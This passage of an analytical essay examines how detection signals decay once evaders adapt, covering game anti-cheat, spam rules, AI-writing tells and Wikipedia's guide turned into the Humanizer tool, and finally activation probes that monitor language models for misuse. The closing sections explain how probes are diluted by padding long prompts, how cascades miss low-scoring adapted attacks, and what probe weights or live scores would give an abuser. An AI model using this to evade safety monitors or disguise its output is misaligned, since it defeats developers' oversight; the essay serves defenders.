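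According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Gabe Newell Responds To Valve Anti-Cheat Spying Rumours*, Newell was willing to describe Valve's check of players' DNS caches only because it no longer worked. Keeping such a check fully secret may also be illegal in some places. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) cites a legal analysis concluding that searching a player's DNS cache generally requires informed consent under European privacy law.

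### How often do cheats stop working?

Collins and colleagues studied more cheats, but less directly, by tracking the status pages of nine sellers for 37 days and recording how often each cheat was available. They also ran 14 tests, such as altering game files or injecting harmless code, on 11 games and ranked the games by how well their anti-cheat software responded.

| Game | Anti-cheat rank | Mean cheat uptime | Cheats tracked |
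|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| Fortnite | 2 | 70% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | 3 | 88% | 9 |
| Rainbow Six Siege | 4 | 83% | 16 |
| The Finals | 5 | 83% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | 6 | 74% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | 7 | 77% | 25 |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | 8 | 72% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | 9 (tied) | 86% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | 9 (tied) | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | 11 | 98% | 3 |

Cheats for games with stronger anti-cheat software tended to have higher prices (a correlation of 0.948) and lower uptime (−0.765). Prices had almost no correlation with a game's popularity (−0.101), so demand is less likely to explain the higher prices. Collins and colleagues suggest that cheats for well-defended games cost more because they take more work to develop.

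Eleven games is a small sample, and Collins and colleagues treated any correlation above 0.5 as significant without reporting a formal test. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.81 to 0.99 for the correlation with price and from about −0.94 to −0.31 for the correlation with uptime, so the link with price is much more certain. Valorant and Fortnite also account for much of the pattern in uptime. Battlefield 2042 had the third-strongest anti-cheat software, yet its cheats were up 88% of the time, compared with 72% for Warzone, which ranked eighth.

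The figures also depend on what sellers reported on their status pages. A seller may be slow to admit that a cheat has stopped working, although customers who lose their accounts can complain in reviews. If the game company delays its bans, the seller may honestly list a cheat as safe after the company has started detecting it. Both problems would make uptime look too high.

A cheat can go down without being detected, because it has to know where the game stores its data and an ordinary update can move that data. When the makers of The Finals released a small fix, half of the cheats that Collins and colleagues were tracking for it went down within a day. A larger patch a few days later mentioned changes to anti-cheat policy, and five cheats went offline for two to seven days before returning. The sellers evidently needed no more than a week to respond, about as long as spammers needed at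 Hotmail, but it isn't clear whether they were evading a new signal or fixing something the patch had incidentally broken.

In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was available for the whole period. A Valorant player willing to change sellers could therefore have cheated on all 37 days, even though the average Valorant cheat was down half the time. Strong anti-cheat software seems mainly to have made cheating more expensive and less convenient.

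One defense in the 2025 talk makes it harder for sellers to spread their costs over many customers. It gives each player a slightly different version of the game and changes that version periodically. Sellers then have to make a separate cheat for each version or one that works on all of them, and both take a lot of time.

### The Dota 2 trap

In 2023, Valve used a different kind of secret signal against Dota 2 cheats that read information the game keeps on a player's computer but doesn't display. PC Gamer's *Valve lured 40,000 Dota cheaters into a trap before banning them* explains that Valve released a patch adding data that the game would never read in normal play but the cheats would. Valve then banned in one day more than 40,000 accounts that had read the data, and described the trap publicly only afterwards.

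The trap largely avoided false alarms, because normal play never read the data. Valve said it had "extremely high confidence that every ban was well-deserved". The 40,000 bans don't show what share of cheaters the trap caught, though, because they leave out cheaters whose software never read that data.

Valve described the trap only after using it against everyone it had caught. Sellers could then change their cheats to avoid that section of data, so this trap probably had little value left. The general method may last longer, because a cheat that shows hidden information has to read hidden data somewhere, and Valve can add new decoys in other places. Sellers would have to work out which data is real after every patch.

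Valve said it wanted to make an example of these players and expected some players to develop new exploits anyway. It seems to have judged that the warning mattered more than any remaining secrecy.

### Why game companies delay bans

Valve also has a long-standing practice of delaying bans. According to Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, VAC flags a cheater's account immediately, but the player sees no sign of this until after a variable delay.

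Riot Games, which makes Valorant and League of Legends, also often detects cheaters immediately but waits before banning them, according to *Vanguard x VALORANT*, a 2024 post by Chavez, a data engineer on its anti-cheat team. If bans were instant, a cheat developer could change the cheat, try it on a new account and see at once whether the change had worked. Chavez says the delay slows this testing, so detection methods stay valid for longer.

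Suppose a seller needs eight rounds of testing, each based on the result of the last. If bans come within a day, the seller can finish in about eight days. If bans take up to two weeks, the seller has to wait that long to conclude that a version is safe, and testing could take 16 weeks. Testing several versions at once would be faster but would use up more accounts, so delaying bans works best where accounts are expensive. In South Korea, where players need a national identity number, Riot Games' *Vanguard hits new bans per second record* reports that bans tied to those numbers are remarkably effective at keeping cheaters out for longer.

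While a ban is delayed, honest players have to keep playing against the cheater. After Riot brought its Vanguard anti-cheat system to League of Legends in 2024, the average number of matches a cheater played before a ban fell from more than 45 to fewer than 10. Another member of the team, mirageofpenguins, says in the post */dev* that the remaining delay is mostly deliberate. League of Legends matches usually have ten players, so a cheater who plays ten matches before a ban can spoil a match for another player up to 90 times. Riot was developing a feature for Valorant that would restore the ranking points players lost to a cheater.

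According to mirageofpenguins, faster bans would prompt cheat developers to update sooner, and Riot would then take longer to detect the new versions. This is plausible, but Riot hasn't published a comparison between signals with immediate and delayed bans. Delaying bans also can't help much when sellers can read the check itself, as they probably did with Valve's 13-day check. It should help more when the detection runs on the company's servers, where outsiders see only the bans.

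The console version of Valorant shows how quickly cheaters can respond to visible enforcement. Before it launched in June 2024, Riot's staff cheated in internal matches to generate training data for detecting players who disguise a mouse and keyboard as a controller. Riot issued the first bans within hours and saw cheaters trying to adapt that same weekend. Chavez doesn't say whether any succeeded. Riot withheld the number of cheaters it had found on consoles to avoid giving them "bragging rights".

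Companies delay some bans for financial reasons rather than to protect a signal. *Identify As A Human Does* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies sometimes wait until a game's refund period has passed, because cheaters are paying customers too. They may then ban many cheaters at once when complaints increase.

### Can cheaters disguise how they play?

A new version of a cheat may have a new signature but still give the player inhuman aim, so server-side anti-cheat software looks at how people play. Alangari and Alharbi reproduce a set of expert ratings, based on judgment rather than measurement, in which detecting known cheat programs scores 1 out of 4 for resistance to tampering and statistical analysis on the server scores 3.

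Zhang, Sun and colleagues built a detector called HAWK that analyzes recordings of Counter-Strike: Global Offensive matches. It looks at a player's sequence of actions, at statistics such as reaction time, and at whether the player's aim fits the rest of their play, since someone who moves like a beginner but shoots like an expert is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues argue that HAWK is hard to evade because its signals are intrinsic to cheating, meaning that cheaters have to play differently from normal players to gain an unfair advantage.

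In tests on real matches, HAWK caught 73% of aimbot users and 85% of wallhack users. It also flagged 28% of the players labeled honest in the aimbot test and 25% in the wallhack test. About a tenth of the players were cheaters, so by those labels only about a quarter of the flags were correct. The true share is somewhat higher because some cheaters had escaped the official checks. The gaming platform later confirmed that 12 of 60 flagged players who had been labeled honest had used aimbots or wallhacks. Zhang and colleagues still want a human to review every case before a ban.

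The HAWK paper tested whether the detector would keep working as cheats changed by dividing 16 days of aimbot data into successive groups of 40 matches. The platform banned aimbot users en masse during the tenth group, and sellers usually update their cheats within a few days of such a ban. HAWK's performance stayed within a small range before and after the ban.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody was using HAWK to ban players, so cheat sellers had no reason to evade it. If they changed their cheats after the mass ban, they did so to get past the platform's existing checks, and a new signature may have been enough for that. The test also varied how many groups of matches HAWK trained on, so it didn't follow one fixed detector over time. The labels came from the platform's own bans, so a player using an updated cheat that the platform missed would have been labelled honest, and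 HAWK's recall wouldn't have fallen if it missed them too.

Cheats have already changed to evade behavioral detection. Collins and colleagues report that aimbots that imitate a person's natural aim have largely replaced ones that instantly snap to a target. They expect sellers to follow trends in behavioral analysis and adapt their cheats. Players can also switch a cheat on only when they are losing.

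Members of the HAWK team later tested a new detector against some of this disguised play. *XGUARDIAN* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) detects cheaters from how their aim moves in the moments around each kill. For the test, the researchers picked 22 cheaters whose aim was within 10% of the honest average on at least one measure, and two expert players confirmed that the cheating was hard to spot. The detector caught 18 of the 22, or 82%. The paper also reports recall of up to 90.7%, but that figure is an average over cheaters and honest players, not the share of cheaters caught.

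With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%. More importantly, these cheaters weren't trying to fool this detector, and it is much easier to resemble honest players on one measure than on all of them. The test shows that ordinary caution often isn't enough to avoid detection, but it didn't measure how well a seller who had studied the detector could do.

Zhang, Sun and Qian also argue on theoretical grounds that cheaters who still get an illegal advantage will stand out, and that those who imitate normal players perfectly will get no benefit from cheating. But normal players vary widely in skill, so a mediocre player whose cheat imitates a very good one would win far more often while staying within the range of human play. The detector would then have to tell that player from real experts, which is already difficult. The false positives that the researchers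 chose for a study of human reviewers were experienced players.

Some advantages from cheating don't show up in a player's aim. Zhang, Sun and Qian acknowledge that their detector can't assess players who don't kill anyone. It also misses cheaters who turn off a wallhack during fights or pass what they see to teammates. They regard such behavior as rare, but it could become more common if companies relied on this kind of detector.

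Still, avoiding detection can make a cheat less useful. After Vanguard came to League of Legends, Riot found that cheating improved players' win rates slightly less than before. Many cheaters had switched to programs that read the screen instead of the game's memory, which mirageofpenguins describes as "not very good", and others had gone back to playing by hand. Riot also reported that the share of ranked matches with a cheater fell below 1% for the first time in nearly four years. Changes to the game may explain part of the drop in how much cheating improved win rates, and Riot can only count the cheaters it detects. But if the figures are roughly right, Vanguard helped even against cheaters who evaded it, because they were left with worse cheats.

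## Does publication speed the decay, or would abusers find out anyway?

SpamAssassin's developers published their rules, and one of those rules still matched a good portion of spam a year later. Valve kept its check of players' DNS caches secret, but the check stopped working after 13 days. These cases can't show whether publishing a signal makes it fail sooner, because the signals also differed in who wanted to evade them, how hard that was and how quickly evaders could test their changes.

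### The comparison that would settle it

To isolate the effect of publication, a defender would have to disclose a signal to some abusers, hide it from others, and otherwise treat both groups the same, including the penalties they face and how quickly they find out whether an attempt has failed. Suppose recall fell from 80% to 30% among abusers who knew the signal, and from 80% to 50% among those who didn't. Publication would then account for 20 points of the 50-point fall. The other 30 points of the fall would have happened without publication, through trial and error or ordinary drift.

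Abusers share what they know, so those who weren't told about a signal might soon learn of it. A defender could instead take 20 similar signals, publish ten at random and act on all 20 in the same way. Leaks between abusers would then matter less, although someone who had read about the ten published signals might start looking for the rest.

Most historical cases have no comparison group that was kept from seeing the signal. Every spammer could download the same SpamAssassin rules, and every Spanish firm could know the revenue threshold. Publication also tends to coincide with use, so spammers can read a new filter's rules at about the same time as they start to see it block their messages. Mason's rule is a partial exception, because it was public for four months before it was widely used, and its matches barely changed in that time. Publication alone seems to have had little effect there,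 though perhaps no spammer was reading the repository.

Defenders also choose what to publish and when, which can bias the evidence on whether publication speeds decay. Newell described Valve's check to answer accusations of spying, after the check had already stopped working. Anyone who counted it as a disclosed signal would wrongly blame his statement for its failure. If defenders publish only the signals they expect to survive, publication can instead look less harmful than it is.

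### Paying people to game a rule

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, came closest to making this comparison, in a field experiment in Nairobi. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. The app imitated lending apps, common in Kenya, that decide whom to lend to based on phone use.

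Each week, the app offered participants a challenge. One challenge paid up to 1,000 shillings, or about 10 dollars, if the app predicted from their phone use that they had a high income. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like an intelligent person or a very active user. Some participants saw only the goal and the maximum reward. Other participants, chosen at random, also saw which behaviors counted, how much each one paid, and a calculator that showed what they would earn if they changed their behavior.

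The standard rule for income paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and 0.065 cents for each incoming text, and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Participants who didn't know the rule made about 7 fewer calls and sent 14 more texts than in weeks without a challenge, and both changes lowered their pay. Those who saw the rule made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. All four estimates are very noisy, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero.

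The effect on accuracy was easier to see. Björkegren and colleagues measured the gap between what a rule paid each person and what it should have paid, given the person's true characteristics. The table gives the root mean square of these gaps across all three kinds of challenge:

| Rule | Hidden | Revealed | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 | 23% |
| Designed to resist manipulation | $3.80 | $4.31 | 13% |

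To design the resistant rule, the researchers first measured how easily people could change each behavior, by paying them directly to do more of it. In their model, if a rule pays $\beta_j$ for one more unit of behavior $j$, and $c_j$ measures how fast the cost of changing that behavior rises, a person changes it by

$$\Delta x_j = \frac{\beta_j}{c_j}$$

For outgoing texts, $c_j$ was only 0.035, so the standard rule's deduction should lead people to send about 11 fewer texts (0.395 / 0.035). For outgoing calls, $c_j$ was 0.591, so the larger payment per call should produce only about one extra call. The resistant rule kept most of the weight on calls and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters. It also dropped incoming texts and used evening texts instead.

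Björkegren and colleagues estimate the cost of transparency at no more than about 8%. They compare the error of the resistant rule when public ($4.31) with that of the standard rule when secret ($4.00), which is the right comparison for a defender deciding whether to replace a secret rule with a public one. But publishing the resistant rule still raised its error by 13%, so the design reduced the damage from publication without removing it.

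The rules were also weak to begin with. Even when the standard rule was hidden, its typical error was larger than the average payment of $3.23, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income. Each figure in the table is based on 216 to 252 weeks of individual participation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

The experiment differs from abuse detection mainly in feedback. Participants with a hidden rule had a week to guess it and little opportunity to test their guesses, whereas a spammer can send trial messages all day. The experiment therefore compares people who knew the rule with people who had almost no way to discover it, which probably makes publication look more important than it would be for spam. But the participants were ordinary phone users with a few dollars at stake. Professional abusers would have studied a published rule for longer and might have done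 more damage.

The paper also cites a case with much higher stakes, in which Colombia told local officials the eligibility rule for a social program. The manipulation that followed was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget. Some officials might eventually have worked out the rule on their own, but there was no region where it stayed hidden to compare them with.

### The words that gave chatbots away

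AI writing provides a much larger natural experiment. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, certain words became far more common in scientific papers because chatbots overused them. In March and April 2024, researchers publicly named some of these words, including "intricate", "pivotal" and "realm". "Delve" became the most famous. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) cites *Delving into "delve"*, a web post from March 31, 2024.

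Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked how often words typical of chatbots appeared in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. The words that had been publicized as signs of chatbot writing began to decline in April 2024, within weeks of the publicity. Other words typical of chatbots, such as "significant" and "additionally", kept rising.

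All these words were public. Geng and Trotta had named "significant" and "additionally" in a paper that April, but it had only 11 citations when they counted, compared with 87 and 58 for the two papers that named the words whose use fell. The contrast is therefore between widely known signals and little-known ones. This fits Wilton's impression that posting a spam rule on a mailing list did more damage than leaving it available for download.

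Another weakness of the comparison is that the famous words were not chosen at random. People noticed "delve" because it had been rare, and writers can easily drop a rare word. "Significant" is so common in science that it makes nobody suspicious, and it is hard to avoid when reporting statistics. The famous words might have disappeared first even if all the words had received equal publicity.

Ordinary changes in fashion are a less likely explanation. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) examined the 100 words whose use changed most in each of nine three-year periods. Many more style words rose and then fell in use in 2022 to 2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods. Words that reflected a paper's topic showed no comparable jump. But Jagadeesan and colleagues couldn't tell whether writers had changed their habits or were using newer models.

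### Did the writers change, or the models?

Some researchers attributed the decline in the use of "delve" to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta replied that the decline had begun in April, too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. A test in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) supports them. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version released that July, used "delve" only 7% less often than the older GPT-3.5 and more than four times as often as papers on arXiv. A writer who switched to the new model and didn't edit its text would still have overused the word. The early decline therefore probably came from people who edited the word out or told the chatbot to avoid it.

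In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had 11 models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts and found that the newer ones no longer used "delve" and "intricate". Writers using the newer models could therefore avoid these words without knowing that they were detection signals.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined papers from CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. The table gives uses per 10,000 words:

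| Word | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve" | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| "Underscore" | 0.12 | 0.83 | 1.23 |

"Delve" and "underscore" both appear on published lists of chatbot favorites. The CHI study argues that authors hiding their use of AI would have avoided all such words, so the models must have changed. Some authors may have heard only about "delve", which weakens this argument. But a change in models does help explain the use of "underscore", which appears much more often in GPT-4o mini's output than in GPT-3.5's. CHI takes place once a year, and authors submitted the 2024 papers in September 2023, so the study's figures can't show what happened in the spring of 2024.

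In engineering articles, the words that Geng and Trotta had seen rising also began to fall later. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) tracked 31 marker words in 1.8 million articles. Their combined frequency peaked in June 2025 at 58.4 per 10,000 words and fell to 51.5 by December. "Additionally" dropped by 28% between the two halves of the year, while "robust" rose by 32% and "paradigm" by 78%. Few people would think of "additionally" as a sign of AI, so its decline looks more like an effect of new models than of writers trying to hide their AI use, though Cokyasar couldn't separate the two.

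Most plausibly, writers reacted first and the models changed later. Publicity may have contributed to both changes, if developers trained their models to stop using words that people mocked. In that case, publishing a signal removed it even from the text of people who had never heard of it. A detection signal that depends on a particular model's habits is highly incidental, because a company can remove it for all its customers with one update.

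AI use rose even as the signal weakened. In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) estimated that AI-assisted astronomy papers used marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in early 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026. The share of papers with signs of AI assistance rose from about 20% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. The 2025 estimate depends on how common the words would have been without AI, but it was at least 36% in every variant they tried.

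The excess over ordinary writing therefore shrank from 250% to 50%, halving about every 16 months. Saad and Ting measured how often words appeared, not how many papers a fixed detector would have caught, so this isn't a half-life for recall. The decline is still very slow for a signal that anyone could read about and remove by searching for a few words.

Most of these authors had little reason to avoid words known to signal AI use. Those who disclosed using AI mostly said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, which many journals allow. "Underscore" and "notably" were still becoming more common in AI-assisted astronomy papers in 2026. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that the share of articles containing "underscores" in journals from MDPI, a large publisher, rose from 0.8% in 2021 to 22.8% in 2025.

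Signals based on what AI text lacks may be harder to remove. Geng and Trotta saw "is" and "are" become steadily rarer in abstracts, and Geng and colleagues later found the same for "the" and "of". *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) suggests that such words could be useful markers because they are difficult to evade. A writer can easily delete "delve", but would have to rework many sentences to restore the usual number of small words. But a model update could restore them without any effort from the writer.

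### Wikipedia's list becomes a tool

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have spent years compiling a public guide to the signs of AI writing, to help them find poorly written AI text there. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) mentions generic phrasing, exaggerated claims of importance and a lack of concrete detail. *This plugin uses Wikipedia’s AI-spotting guide* (Roth, 2026) adds vague attributions and chatbot pleasantries such as "I hope this helps!"

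In January 2026, the entrepreneur Siqi Chen turned the guide into Humanizer, a free add-on for Claude Code that tells the model to avoid 24 patterns from the guide. Edwards (2026), in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, reported that more than 1,600 people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub within about two days. A later listing, *humanizer*, by blader (Chen's username), showed over 22,000 bookmarks. Chen says in *Humanizer* that an AI agent from the company Nous Research now comes with a version of the tool preinstalled.

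Bookmarks measure interest rather than use, but the case shows how publication can make adapting easier. Before Humanizer, a person who wanted to hide AI writing had to read the guide and edit the text by hand. Now one person has read the guide for everyone, much as a cheat developer studies detection methods for paying customers. The guide is useful as an instruction to a model because it is detailed, which is also why it is useful to volunteer editors.

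Even so, some of the signs on the list were still spreading in 2026, including the habit of defining a thing by contrast with what it isn't. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in papers on natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. Its rate in papers from January to September 2026 was seven times the rate in 2019. When researchers revised their papers, the phrase became slightly more common on average. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, because these researchers are experts on language models and their reviewers had started to complain about the habit.

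Newer models also introduced this signal after people had learned to recognize earlier ones. Zamaraeva and colleagues had several models write papers from real titles and abstracts. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more often than authors did in 2019, while GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 used it in every paper they wrote. A defender who stopped updating their list of signals in 2024 would have missed it.

None of these measurements isolates the people who used Humanizer. Someone trying to get AI text past Wikipedia's editors has more reason to use it than a scientist whose journal allows help with language, so the list may have lost much more of its value on Wikipedia than in scientific papers.

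### Public signals that lasted and secret ones that didn't

Publication clearly isn't enough to destroy a signal, and secrecy isn't enough to protect one:

| Signal | Public or secret | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mason's spam rule | Public | Still useful after a year | Spammers couldn't easily update pirated software |
| Spanish revenue threshold | Public | About two thirds of firms just above it stayed there | Hiding sales was risky, or firms were honest |
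| "Underscore" in astronomy papers | Public | Still rising in 2026 | Authors had little to lose |
| Valve's DNS check | Secret | Failed after 13 days | Sellers' income was at stake, and the evidence was easy to erase |
| Hotmail's new filter techniques | Secret | Spammers adapted within a week | Large audience and instant feedback from test accounts |

The secret signals protected valuable targets from professionals, who could easily change their methods. At Hotmail, they could also test each change immediately. People evading the public signals had less to gain or found it harder to change. This suggests that the value of the target, the ease of changing and the speed of feedback can affect a signal's decay more than publication does.

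Five hand-picked cases can't establish this as a general rule. Defenders may keep a signal secret when they know publication would ruin it, and publish only the signals that would survive. The table would then look much the same even if publication did a lot of harm. The Kenyan experiment avoids this problem because it tested the same rules both hidden and revealed, and publication did make a difference there.

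The results fit together if publication matters most when abusers have no other quick way to learn. Suppose feedback and ordinary drift alone would give a signal a half-life of $h_f$, and publication alone would give it a half-life of $h_p$. If the two work independently and at steady rates, the half-life $h$ of the published signal is given by

$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{h_f} + \frac{1}{h_p}$$

If publication alone would give a signal a half-life of 30 days, publishing a signal that would otherwise have a half-life of 7 days shortens it to 5.7 days, so the defender loses little. A half-life of 180 days would fall to 26, so publication would destroy most of that signal's value.

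Valve's Dota 2 trap is an extreme case of slow feedback, since cheaters learned nothing from it until Valve banned them. The trap might have caught almost nobody if Valve had described it beforehand.

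## What still works when abusers know that activation probes are running?

A spammer who reads one of SpamAssassin's rules can see what to change in a message. An activation probe consists of numerical weights that make sense only inside one particular AI model, so it has no rule for an abuser to read. Abusers can easily find out that probes exist. Google DeepMind disclosed in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that it had deployed them, and Anthropic uses them too, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026). How much that knowledge helps an abuser depends on what the probe responds to and what else the abuser knows about it.

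### From activations to a score

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a vector of activations, a list of numbers that represents the token in light of the text before it. In Beam, the model that Alfano and colleagues monitored, each vector contains 5,120 numbers.

To build a probe, developers run messages that they have labeled harmful or harmless through the model and record the activations, often from a layer near the middle. They then look for weights that give harmful messages higher scores. In the simplest design, a linear probe, the score of token $j$ is a weighted sum of its activations:

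$$s_j = w \cdot x_j = w_1 x_{j1} + w_2 x_{j2} + \dots + w_d x_{jd}$$

Suppose the vector had only three numbers, 1.2, 0.4 and 2.0, and the weights were 1.5, −1 and 0.8. The token's score would be 1.8 − 0.4 + 1.6 = 3.

The probe then has to combine the scores of all $n$ tokens in a message. It can average them, add a constant $b$, and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

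The provider flags the message if $p$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Suppose a message has 20 tokens, and ten score 3 and ten score 0. The average score is 1.5. If $b$ is −1, $p$ is $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62, so the provider would flag the message at a threshold of 0.5.

The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little work. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Anthropic found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. More elaborate probes are still tiny: the one that Alfano and colleagues built for Beam has about 350,000 parameters, compared with about 500 billion in Beam. That probe also keeps a running memory of the conversation, so its score for each token depends on earlier messages too.

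### The trouble with long messages

Averaging works badly when a harmful request is a small part of a long message. If the 20-token message were padded with 980 tokens of ordinary text, the average would fall from 1.5 to 0.03 and the final score from 0.62 to 0.27. The provider would no longer flag the message, even though it contains the same request.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found this problem in practice. They built probes to recognize requests for help with hacking, and trained most of these probes without any long prompts. They then tested them on prompts filled with software code, many close to a million tokens long. For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they were monitoring, read and judge each prompt.

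| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest scores only | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens deserve more weight. With $a_j$ for a token's weight and $v_j$ for its score, the result is

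$$\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

At a million tokens, even giving harmful tokens much more weight isn't enough. If the probe gives each of ten harmful tokens 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, those ten still supply only about 1% of the total weight among 900,000 ordinary tokens.

Using only the highest scores avoids this dilution, but it makes every token in a long message another chance for a false alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) calculates that a false-alarm rate of 5% per check grows to 40% over ten independent checks.

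Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each ten-token window and uses the highest average. In the example above, the ten harmful tokens would fill one window if they were consecutive, and the message would score $\sigma(3-1)$, or 0.88, however much text surrounded them. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but was 22 times as expensive, a serious drawback for a provider that has to retrain often.

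### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

A provider can use a cheap probe on all traffic and a more expensive language model on the cases where the probe is unsure. This arrangement is called a cascade and needs two thresholds:

$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{pass} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{larger model decides} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{flag} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

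With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, the message that scored 0.62 would go to the larger model. Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. Their error measure counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The error bars were wide, so the cost saving is better established than the accuracy gain.

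*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic. Its first stage never refuses requests but passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, so it can flag more traffic without annoying users. The system was about as robust as the single classifier it was compared with and cut the extra computation by a factor of 5.4. Cunningham and colleagues then got better results by combining linear probes with classifiers that read the text.

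Probes and text classifiers seem to make different mistakes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations where a lot was at stake, such as those about medical advice. They sent the cases with probe scores nearest the median to a second model and averaged the two scores. This worked better than either monitor alone, even when the second model was worse than the probe. Alone, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model.

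Adaptation can still hurt a cascade badly if it lowers the probe's scores, because the larger model never sees a message that scores below $\tau_1$. If the larger model catches a share $r_L$ of the abuse that reaches it, the cascade's recall is

$$r = P(p \ge \tau_2 \mid \text{abuse}) + r_L\,P(\tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \mid \text{abuse})$$

Suppose that of 100 abusive messages, 50 score high, 40 are uncertain and 10 score low, and the larger model catches 80% of the uncertain ones. The cascade catches 50 + 32 = 82. If abusers adapt until 20 score high, 40 are uncertain and 40 score low, it catches only 20 + 32 = 52, even though the larger model is as good as before. The provider could lower $\tau_1$ so that 30 of the 40 low-scoring messages also reach the larger model. If it caught 80% of those too, recall would rise to 76%, but the provider would have to pay to run the larger model on many more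 harmless messages.

### What an abuser might know

"Knowing about the probe" can mean several things, and they help an abuser to very different degrees:

| What the abuser knows | What this allows in principle | Can the provider hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probes are in use | Taking more care, or moving to another service | Hardly, since companies publish it |
| Which harms they cover | Sticking to harms the probe doesn't cover | Partly, though blocks and usage rules give hints |
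| How they are built | Looking for weaknesses of that design | Yes, by not publishing it |
| The trained weights or live scores | Checking attempts in advance and measuring progress | Yes, unless they leak |

An abuser who knows that probes are running still doesn't know what to change. Some abusers will leave for a service without probes, and others will be no more worried about probes than they already were about text classifiers.

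Knowing what a probe covers is most useful to abusers who can choose among several kinds of harm. Alfano and colleagues built a probe that implements a fixed policy on hacking, and they note that extending it to biological weapons would take new training data, policies and tests. Someone who wants help with hacking gains much less from knowing that the probe covers hacking, because the only sure way to stay outside its coverage is to give up that goal.

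Companies have published many details of how they build probes. Alfano and colleagues report the layer they read, the size of each component and the training settings. By their account, OpenAI's *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (November 2026) describes a probe that combines attention with a decay and learns from labels on whole turns of a conversation. They also cite October 2026 work by the company Goodfire, which built hacking monitors for the Kimi K3 model and described how to run them inside the software that serves it. Such papers can reveal general weaknesses, such as the failure of averaging on long prompts, but they also let other providers fix them. The paper alone doesn't give an abuser the probe's weights or, for a closed model, a way to compute the activations. If anyone can download the model, an abuser could train a rough copy of the probe, but nobody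 knows in advance how closely it would match the original.

Disclosing weights or live scores would help abusers far more. An abuser who sees scores can tell whether each change made detection more or less likely, rather than only whether an attempt was blocked. With the weights and a copy of the model, they could compute these scores without sending the provider anything. Lowd and Meek proved that outsiders can efficiently learn to evade linear classifiers, but their proof assumes that the adversary can change the features directly. A user can change only the text, and each word affects thousands of activations at once, so the proof doesn't establish how many trials it would take to evade a probe.

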